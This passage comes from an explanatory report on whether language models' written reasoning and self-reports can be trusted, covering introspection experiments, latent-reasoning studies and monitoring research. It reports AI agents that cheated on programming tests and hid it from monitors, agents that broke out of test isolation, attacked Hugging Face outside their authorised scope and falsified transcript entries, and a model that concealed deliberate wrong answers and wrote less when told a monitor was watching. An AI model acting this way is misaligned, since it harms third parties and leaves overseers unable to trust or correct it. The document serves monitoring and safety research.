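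They first tried the method on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training. One model had learned to write shorter reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the monitorability this model had lost and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The new training raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few false alarms. The model also went from cheating in 86% of its attempts to 27%.

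That last change makes the result harder to interpret. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the model behaves as before but its reasoning exposes more, from replacement, where both its reasoning and its behaviour change. The drop in cheating was mostly replacement. A developer would welcome the drop, but it doesn't show that the model had become more open about what it used to do. The better detection of the remaining cheating is closer to revelation.

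The training also helped monitors with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to read. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether the model would give a safe response. The evidence that the model's answers came to depend more on the written reasoning is weaker. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, the share of texts with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the average text grew from 71 to 115 sentences.

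Training of this kind gives the model an incentive but doesn't constrain it the way its architecture does. A standard transformer can't exceed the depth of its forward pass, whatever its training rewards. The new reward only makes some ways of writing more likely, so a model that could reason silently before the training may still be able to afterward. Later training with other rewards could also undo the change, a possibility Anwar and colleagues leave to future work.

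They also say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks monitorable while still being able to conceal things. Training without feedback from a monitor should help, because the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. On the science questions, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its own reasoning text once they accounted for length.

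The training rewards text that distinguishes one output from another when the prompt stays the same, which is a different kind of information from what was missing in the thyroid cases. The patient's sex never varies within a single prompt, so mentioning it earns no extra reward unless it makes the diagnosis easier to predict. Reasoning that goes from the hormone levels to a clear diagnosis already makes the diagnosis predictable. The training could therefore succeed completely by its own measure and still produce text that omits the influence of the patient's sex.

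## Experiments on models' accounts of reasoning they did not write

The tests described so far need text that the model wrote before its answer. A model that answers at once leaves no such text to cut, paraphrase or corrupt, so anyone who wants to know how it reached the answer has to ask it. Researchers can check its reply by tracing the silent computation and comparing it with the model's description, or by planting something in the hidden states and seeing whether the model reports it.

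### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such trace. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in a single word, then traced the features behind its answer, 95. A feature is a pattern in the hidden states that responds to something people can recognize, such as a number ending in 6.

The model had worked along two routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature that works like one entry in an addition table. This feature responded to a 6 and a 9 in the ones place and made answers ending in 5 more likely. Combining the two results gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

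When the researchers asked how it had reached its answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is partly right, since the model did use the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the traced routes include no carrying. The 9 in the tens place came from the estimate, which the description leaves out.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Human writing contains many worked sums that carry the 1, so a model that predicts such writing well will describe the same steps when asked about a sum. But it must also predict numbers in text that shows no working. The researchers found the same table-entry feature active in columns of astronomical measurements and in a list of journal citations, where it helped the model predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the entry for two numbers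 ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Training a model to predict text rewards any internal method that gives the right number, whether or not the model's explanation matches that method.

A reader therefore learns very little about the model's method from the schoolbook account, because the model would probably have given the same account if it had remembered the sum or had really carried the 1.

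Anthropic's tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and the tools can introduce artifacts. The untraced part could include a carrying step, although the model's description would still omit the estimate. The example is also just one sum on one model, so it shows that such misdescriptions happen but not how often.

Written reasoning can contain similar misdescriptions. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but they found no sign of any such calculation. That line was a self-report, even though it came before the answer. By contrast, when they asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the matching features were active. A chain of thought can therefore contain both reasoning steps and claims about work done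 silently, and the argument for trusting written reasoning covers only the steps.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Tracing even a short prompt takes hours. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey avoided tracing by putting a known concept into the model's hidden states, so he already knew what an accurate report would mention. To get a vector for bread, he recorded the model's hidden state in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its hidden states at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

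Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. To succeed, it had to say it noticed something before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials with nothing injected, Anthropic's released models never claimed to notice anything.

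That second figure matters as much as the first, because a model that always answered yes would detect every injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. Before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that had none, so its answers gave no indication of whether an injection was present.

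Lindsey also checked whether injecting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes. The injections did not make yes more common on unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. He also tested whether the model claims to notice something because this gives it a chance to talk about the injected concept. When he told Opus 4.1 that it could discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

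These checks cover only whether the model detected and named the concept. Opus 4.1 also described one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that the model may invent such details. The result also depends on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspection.

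Noticing an injection and naming it are largely separate abilities. Macar and colleagues point out that naming can be easy, because a vector for bread pushes the model towards the word "bread" anyway. To notice the injection, the model has to detect that its hidden state doesn't fit the rest of the context. In Gemma, features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an anomaly even when they can't reliably identify it. When they can't, they tend to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". If a model writes that it notices an injected thought about apples, it may have detected the injection but guessed the topic,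 and a reader couldn't tell this from the wording.

The rates also depend on how developers have trained a model to talk about itself. Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's hidden states. At the injection strength they used for this comparison, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the model both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, without increasing false alarms. Low rates in ordinary models may therefore understate what the models could report.

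### How the information reaches the report

When a model answers a question about its earlier hidden states, it is already processing later tokens, so the information has to reach the current position, which it can do through attention in a transformer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* traced this process in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The prompt listed ten labelled tokens, and the researchers added a concept vector to the hidden state at one of them or at none. The model had to give that token's label or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not use its own text as a clue.

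On average across six sets of labels, the models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. With nothing injected, they wrongly named a position in 11% to 37% of trials. The researchers chose concepts on which each model had done well in earlier trials, so accuracy would presumably be lower for an arbitrary concept.

In each model, one or two attention heads (the components through which a layer reads earlier tokens) had the most influence on which position the model reported. After an injection, they attended more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected them to a different token, the models reported that token's position more often than any other, though less consistently in Gemma. A separate group of 32 heads in earlier layers influenced whether the model reported any change. Resetting their outputs to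 normal could suppress the report even when the other heads were supplying the position. A model can therefore have the relevant information close to its output and still not report it.

According to the same study, Singh and colleagues argue that models in such experiments may only be detecting anomalies in a generic way, and Hahami and colleagues found that yes-or-no tests partly measure a general shift towards yes. Asking for a position deals with the second objection, since leaning towards yes does not help a model choose token 6 over token 3. The study's answer to the first is that anomaly detection can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change. That seems fair as a definition, but noticing a disturbance that an experimenter introduced is a much smaller achievement for a model than describing how it worked out an answer.

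However, attention can't carry a result back down the layers. If an intermediate result first appears near the top of the network, a later token can read it only there, with few layers left to turn it into a description. The injections that worked best were in the middle or upper-middle layers, with plenty of layers after them. Results that arise in later layers of a real computation may be harder for the model to report.

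### Predicting and describing their own behaviour

Before concept-injection experiments, researchers tested models' self-knowledge by asking them to predict their own behaviour. In the best-known work of this kind, summarized by Lindsey, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves.

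In both cases, the researchers checked the predictions against behaviour. A model could predict its own answer by silently working it out, without representing how it did so. Laine and colleagues came closer to testing whether models know the reasons for their answers. They gave models situations in which two decision rules would apply equally well and asked which rule the model would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

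Plunkett and colleagues had more success by training GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to weigh several attributes when making choices, using randomly generated weights, and then asking the models to report those weights. The models could state them fairly accurately without seeing any of their choices, and training them on such reports made the reports better. This answers one doubt raised by the addition case, where the model could have learned the schoolbook method from human writing. No human text contains the random weights, so the reports must have drawn on what the training changed inside the model.

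However, the reports described a general tendency. A model might correctly state that it gives rent three times as much weight as location when choosing between flats, yet pick the second flat in a particular pair because it was listed second. Checking a self-report against trained weights doesn't test whether the model can describe the computation behind a single answer, which is what a user who asks "how did you get that?" wants to know.

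A model can be right about itself without using the process it describes. Anthropic found that Claude by default declines to answer questions about people. Features for familiar names switch this default off, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about an invented Michael Batkin. These features respond to the name, and Lindsey notes that they seem to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. The model usually has facts about people whose names are familiar, but if it has no other information about the person, it may make up an answer.

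### Access without constraint

A self-report has access to a hidden state if it depends causally on that state, which Lindsey calls grounding. A text is constrained by a computation if the computation has to go through the text, so that a mistake in the text can spoil the result. The injection experiments are evidence that the hidden state affects the report, but none of them could show that the report affects the answer, because the model settled the answer before it wrote the report.

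| Experiment | What researchers checked the report against | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku explains 36 + 59 (Anthropic) | The traced features | None in the one case | Does not apply |
| Claude Opus 4.1 detects and names a concept (Lindsey) | The injected concept | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B detects and names a concept (Macar and colleagues) | The injected concept | 4.6% | 0% |
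| The same model with the refusal direction removed | The injected concept | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B picks the altered token (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*) | The injected position | 66% | 12% |

In the first row, the researchers compared the report with a computation that produced an answer. In the other rows, they compared it with something they had inserted. The better results come from the narrower task of detecting or naming one inserted item, which doesn't require describing a sequence of steps or identifying which hidden states mattered to the answer.

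In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended if he added the vector for bread to its hidden states from before the word. Adding the vector after the word did not have a similar effect. So the model was using its earlier hidden states to judge whether it had meant the word. But it then made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when the true reason was that Lindsey had put it there.

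Experiments of this kind deliberately exclude the route that makes written reasoning informative. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the hidden state influences it internally, without going through text the model has already written. Otherwise the model could infer its state by reading its own output, as any outsider could. This rule is sensible for studying introspection, but it also means that better introspection would make reports reflect the hidden state more accurately without making answers depend on the reports. A model with excellent access to its silent reasoning could describe it accurately, but it would do so because of its training, and later training could undo the habit without making any answer worse.

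The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a similar distinction in people, between thinking aloud during a task and recalling one's thoughts afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites their 1980 article, "Verbal Reports as Data". *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens the inner monologue of reasoning models to the introspection people report when they reflect on their own thoughts. The comparison is limited because a model's later steps take its written text as input, whereas people who think aloud may not need to hear their own words to continue.

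Self-reports and written reasoning may also share a limit, because some hidden states may be much easier to put into words than others. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* credits Gurnee and colleagues (2026) with characterizing which states a model can verbalize. Macar and colleagues found that how easily a model could verbalize a concept was correlated (0.605) with the direction in the hidden states that best separated the concepts Gemma detected from those it missed. If both kinds of text draw on the same verbalizable states, they will tend to leave out the same things. Agreement between a model's written reasoning and its later self-report would then be weaker evidence than it seems, even apart from the model's ability to reread what it wrote.

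### Silent steps that look like reasoning

Models with latent recurrence are the obvious place to test self-reports further, because their long chains of reasoning may leave no text. Few if any tests appear to ask such a model to describe its own silent steps. Researchers have mostly studied these models from the outside. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) measures how closely the silent steps correspond to written reasoning, and *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) studies the states of a recurrent model and how outside supervision can improve them. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) stresses that the silent steps in Coconut-style models "have no inherent textual interpretation", so any account of them in words is a translation.

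Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that such a translation can be convincing without explaining the answer. They studied Coconut and CODI, a related design that learns to compress written working into a few hidden states. Earlier researchers had found patterns in both that looked like reasoning. On questions about following links through a graph, Coconut's silent steps seemed to hold several paths at once and gradually give more weight to those that led to the target, like a search that explores all the nearest branches before going deeper. On arithmetic problems, CODI's silent steps contained intermediate results that a person could decode.

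Aswal and colleagues trained small versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 and compared them with controls. The most informative control kept Coconut's training schedule but replaced the recurrent hidden states with learned filler tokens, so the model fed nothing back from one silent step to the next. This model showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, its silent positions contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. In every model, the silent steps matched the order of the written solution less closely as the problem went on, which makes them look less like written working.

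They then removed the silent steps when testing the models.

| Model | Graph questions | Graph, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Filler tokens instead of recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's silent steps resembled a search most closely on the graph questions, but it answered those questions equally well without them. On arithmetic, it lost most of its accuracy without the steps. The Coconut variant with mixed training stages did better on arithmetic without its silent steps.

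A model might use its silent steps when it has them and fall back on another method when it doesn't. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one question, then on another with a different answer, and copied selected hidden states from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the first run's output with

IE = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

where KL measures how far the output's probabilities are from those of the first run, with the copied states (patched) and without them (corrupted). A value of 1 means that copying restored the output completely, and 0 means that it made no difference. On the graph questions, copying the silent steps restored nothing, while copying the states for the question restored a great deal. On arithmetic, copying all the silent steps together had the strongest effect in Coconut and CODI. The models therefore used the steps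 on one task and ignored them on the other, and in between there were degrees of influence.

Suppose Coconut could describe its silent steps and wrote that it had considered two paths through the graph before settling on one. The description might match its hidden states closely enough to pass a test of access, but it would explain the answer poorly, because the answer doesn't depend on those states. An accurate self-report needs to identify the hidden states that affected the answer, and being able to read a state is no evidence that it did. The same reasoning applies to outside tools that put hidden states into words. The models tested were very small, and larger ones may behave differently.

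### Whether the reasoning is latent even when a model writes

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) compares three hypotheses about what carries multi-step reasoning: the sequence of hidden states, the written text, or the additional serial computation that either allows. Wang concludes that the evidence favours the hidden states as a default, with the text as "only a partial interface". If this is true of every model, a critic might say that written reasoning deserves no more trust than a model's account of its silent reasoning.

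Wang points out that written reasoning is often incomplete or unfaithful. Hidden states can also contain information about whether an answer will be correct before the written reasoning reaches that answer, as the early-answer experiments found. Researchers can change how well a model reasons by adjusting a few features in its hidden states, without asking it to write anything. Wang argues that extra computation alone can't account for this, since it doesn't explain why those particular features matter.

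Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang cites Coconut's success on tasks that reward exploring many branches as a sign that latent reasoning works. In tests by Aswal and colleagues, Coconut scored 98% on the graph questions, compared with 79% for a model that wrote out its reasoning, but it did just as well with its silent steps removed. A search carried out in those steps therefore can't explain the advantage. Wang also concedes that many studies change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once, so they can't show which one made the difference.

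It is also unclear how much the hypotheses compete. A model computes every written token from its hidden states and can use a token only by turning it back into hidden states, so in that sense hidden states mediate all of its reasoning. The argument for written reasoning is compatible with this because it requires only that some intermediate results pass through text. Wang accepts that the text regains its importance when a model can't do a task without the written steps.

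Wang's position is an argument against treating a chain of thought as a full record of the reasoning, and a good reason to study hidden states directly, but it does not support self-reports. If most of the reasoning is latent, a model has more to describe in a self-report and still faces no penalty for describing it wrongly. Wang proposes tests that would change the text and the hidden states separately while keeping the amount of computation equal. He says his default would no longer hold if changes to the text repeatedly had the larger effect on the answer.

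## What deployed models have shown

In an experiment, researchers plant the influence themselves, so they know what the model's reasoning should mention. Investigators of a real failure don't know this, and the model's written reasoning may be their best evidence of why it acted as it did.

The largest case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent (a model that can run commands itself) must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

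OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the records at the company for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol.

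### Motives that the actions did not show

Judging by their reasoning, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, though someone who saw only their commands might have concluded that they were out to steal answer keys. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. They wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded, and they hoped to find out how it worked from material at Hugging Face. The investigators had a model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21.

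The reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone. From the commands alone, it would have been hard to tell an agent that misunderstood its instructions from one that understood them and went ahead.

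Agents had developed ways to make a transcript show something other than what they had run, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. In the examples they quote, the agents discussed the false entries openly in their reasoning.

The agents seemed uninterested in disguising the reasoning itself, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." The investigators aren't sure why, but they suggest that because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them. If so, this openness came from training, and different training could remove it. An agent could presumably have decided to join the attack within a forward pass or two, without writing down that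 it knew the attack was out of scope. Some of the lines most useful to investigators may therefore have been written because the agents tended to write such things down, rather than because they needed to.

### What the investigators could not confirm

Wijk and colleagues had the research model's written reasoning but could not run the model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. They therefore couldn't do experiments like those on load-bearing text, which cut or altered a model's reasoning to see what changed. An agent wrote "peers doing it" before it continued, but we don't know whether it would have stopped if no other agents had been involved.

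The transcripts were too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out. They also had no time to check the sorting of motives in detail.

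The investigators' searches found that agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, and only weakly when they did. The rarity of such writing is less informative than what the agents did write, because an agent that planned a short deception silently would have left the same transcript as one that never thought of it. The investigators also cannot rule out more extensive tampering with the record of actions, since skillful tampering would be harder to find.

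Some of the reasoning was hard to understand. The investigators marked phrases whose meaning they were unsure of, and left out one passage because they were too uncertain how to read it. Much of the published reasoning is paraphrase because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts.

The text was also of no use while nobody acted on it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A security tool raised an alarm on June 27, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19. OpenAI says its production guardrails, which it had not applied to these tests, would have detected the incident as unsafe. It estimates that the chain-of-thought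 monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### The reported loops in GPT-6 Astra

Within days of those findings, a dispute began over whether OpenAI's next model would write down as much of its reasoning. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind GPT-6 Astra would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, identifies the technique as "recurrent depth", or looped transformers, and says that OpenAI used it in part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other OpenAI researchers objected that the report had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

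A small example shows what looping does. The blog Astral Codex Ten imagines a transformer with four layers in which the data pass through the middle two layers three times before going on to the last:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The data go through eight layers of processing in sequence, as in an ordinary eight-layer model, and a person cannot read anything between the steps in either design. But the looped model stores only four layers of learned weights, so it has less room for knowledge.

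The more layers a model has, whether looped or stacked, the less often it has to write. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 layers of processing in sequence. A model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes, so it must write intermediate results as text at least nine times. With 200 layers, five passes are enough, and the model may write intermediate results only four times.

This is what Pachocki meant when he said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is accurate, Astra's loops modestly extend ordinary practice, and Astra is very different from a model that reasons entirely in hidden states. But OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 had, so outsiders can't work out the actual depth from this ratio. Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

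Some critics objected to the technique itself. Before Pachocki's statement, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators of the Hugging Face incident had depended heavily on reading chains of thought. According to Kahn, several other experts worried less about Astra than that other companies would adopt looping and extend it until nobody could follow the models' reasoning.

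The four-layer example gives this fear some support. Running the middle layers 50 times instead of three would raise the depth from eight to 102 without adding any weights, whereas a developer who stacks layers needs memory for each new one. Astral Codex Ten points out two limits. Every extra round uses computation on every token, leaving less for writing more tokens. Developers also don't yet know how to train a model to loop until it has finished a problem, partly because models learn from human writing how to reason in text. Both limits depend on economics and technique, so they may not last.

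A company could double its model's depth by stacking layers and attract no criticism. A rule against loops would not cover that model, while a limit on opaque serial depth would apply equally to stacked and looped designs.

### How much less Astra's reasoning reveals

OpenAI also used the tests by Guan and colleagues described earlier to measure monitorability, or how much a reader could learn from Astra's reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability was substantially lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter at the same effort setting, and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap between the two models narrowed as the texts got longer.

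In two sets of tests, on destructive actions and health questions, Astra's reasoning remained less revealing even when it was long. A planted change in the prompt shifted the model's answers, but the reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. This resembles the thyroid cases, where the patient's sex influenced diagnoses without appearing in the reasoning.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often cited the planted influence. In another test, they did better because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. But monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

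This complicates another of OpenAI's findings, that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 of them and Sol in 73. Astra could have fewer flags because it behaves better or because its reasoning reveals less to the monitor. Better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, since the monitor also sees the model's actions and OpenAI expects highly destructive ones to stand out. The two explanations are harder to separate for subtler failures, such as deliberately doing poor work.

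### Control over the wording

A model that can choose what its written reasoning looks like could also choose to leave things out. Until recently, models were bad at controlling their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) describes CoT-Control, a collection of tests in which a model has to follow an instruction about its reasoning while solving a problem. For example, a model might have to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind 5% of the time. Larger models had more control, but control fell with more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and harder problems. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the study that models struggled even when told that someone was monitoring them.

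Astra is much better at it. The table gives results from OpenAI and from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested the model for OpenAI's system card.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
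| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning caught, when the model had orders to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| No-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

GPT-5.5, an earlier model, followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time in OpenAI's test. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the study found.

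Two of OpenAI's examples show why a model's control over the wording of its reasoning can matter a lot or very little. In one, Astra alternated capital and small letters, as instructed, while solving a physics problem. The text still contained the calculation, so a reader could have followed it. In the other, OpenAI asked a factual question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. That text can't have contained the reasoning, and the model evidently didn't need to write anything to recall the fact.

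OpenAI found that Astra's control increased along with its ability to work without writing. A plausible explanation is that the model can write anything it likes only when its calculation doesn't depend on the text.

Astra also changed its reasoning without being told to. In one test, OpenAI told the model to attack a planted target, which it rarely did unprompted. When OpenAI added only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks it would otherwise have caught. Korbak and colleagues had warned that this might happen. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every attack.

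The evidence of a drift towards illegible wording is milder. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's and contains more unclear phrases, although people can generally still understand it. AISI expects some of these phrases would make sense with more context. It tested only single exchanges, and it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible later in long tasks.

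Astra's written reasoning can still be revealing. In every one of a selected group of runs on AISI's simulated hacking tasks, the model considered in writing whether its actions were in scope, then often attacked out-of-scope targets anyway, much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had done.

### Tasks that still need the text

If the necessity guarantee holds, a model could hide its reasoning on easy tasks but not on tasks that require long chains of steps. OpenAI tested something close to this by asking Astra to solve mathematics problems in secret while it did a programming job. It chose problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything Astra wrote and did always detected it. OpenAI found no sign that the model could conceal the necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The deliberate wrong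 answers in the table came from multiple-choice questions, which presumably take much less reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks." This is some of the most direct support from a leading model for the argument for written reasoning. But the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a long calculation leaves many traces. A harmful purpose might take up only a few steps of otherwise legitimate work, as in the lower levels that Bürger and colleagues describe. OpenAI also only instructed the model to hide its work, and a model trained to conceal it might do better.

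The set of tasks that need little written reasoning is also growing. AISI measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon at nearly nine times Sol's. At the pace Ward and colleagues measured, such a rise would have taken just over three years, and Astra's figure already exceeds their projection for 2030. The comparison is rough, because AISI used only competition mathematics, while Ward and colleagues' tests covered many kinds of task. AISI also warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Even so, a model might need no written reasoning for many tasks that seemed to require it a few months earlier. OpenAI says it has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but the model could still write little with reasoning switched on.

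Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the loops caused this. OpenAI is "quite confident" that they don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text in training. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The extra depth could still have helped Astra do more without writing, which is where one would most expect it to help. If Pachocki is right that depth has at most doubled since GPT-4, it seems unlikely to explain the whole rise in the horizon. Better use of the same layers, or more remembered results, could also have contributed.

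If looping is the main cause of the lost monitorability, developers could restore much of it by limiting depth. If training is the cause, an ordinary transformer might also become less monitorable, and limiting depth would only slow the decline. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. The position paper's first author, Tomek Korbak, now works at OpenAI. The Stack quotes him as "deeply worried" by the trend and as saying that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

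## Whether a self-report can be made load-bearing

A self-report comes too late to affect the answer it explains, but a developer could move it earlier. The model could reason silently for a while, describe what it had worked out, and then have to continue from that description. A mistake in the report could then spoil the answer, as a mistake in written reasoning can. Four conditions must hold for the report to constrain the answer as fully as written reasoning does.

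1. Later computation takes the report as input.
2. The silent work has no hidden route around the report to later steps.
3. Later steps read the words in their ordinary meaning.
4. Later steps need the particular content that a reader wants to know.

Each of these can fail in the sum used earlier. Suppose a model is calculating 17 × 24 + 389. It does the multiplication silently and reports "I multiplied 17 by 24 and got 408". If it has already given its final answer, the report cannot change that answer. If its hidden states still encode 408, it can add 389 to that value and ignore the report. If training has taught it to write every number ten too high and correct for this when reading, it will write 418 and read it as 408. Even if the model does add 389 to the reported 408, it uses only the number. The words "I multiplied" could still be false, because a model that had remembered the product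 would reach the same answer.

| Design | Later steps use the report | No hidden bypass | Ordinary meaning | Content needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking afterwards | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Rewarding agreement with measured hidden states | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Rebuilding the hidden state from the description | Only a separate network does | No | So far, but under pressure | Only to rebuild the state |
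| Erasing the hidden state and continuing from text | Yes | Yes, after the erasure | Probably | Some of it |

### Asking afterwards

The simplest design is to ask the model a follow-up question, without a training signal. In the concept-injection tests, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept about 20% of the time when asked.

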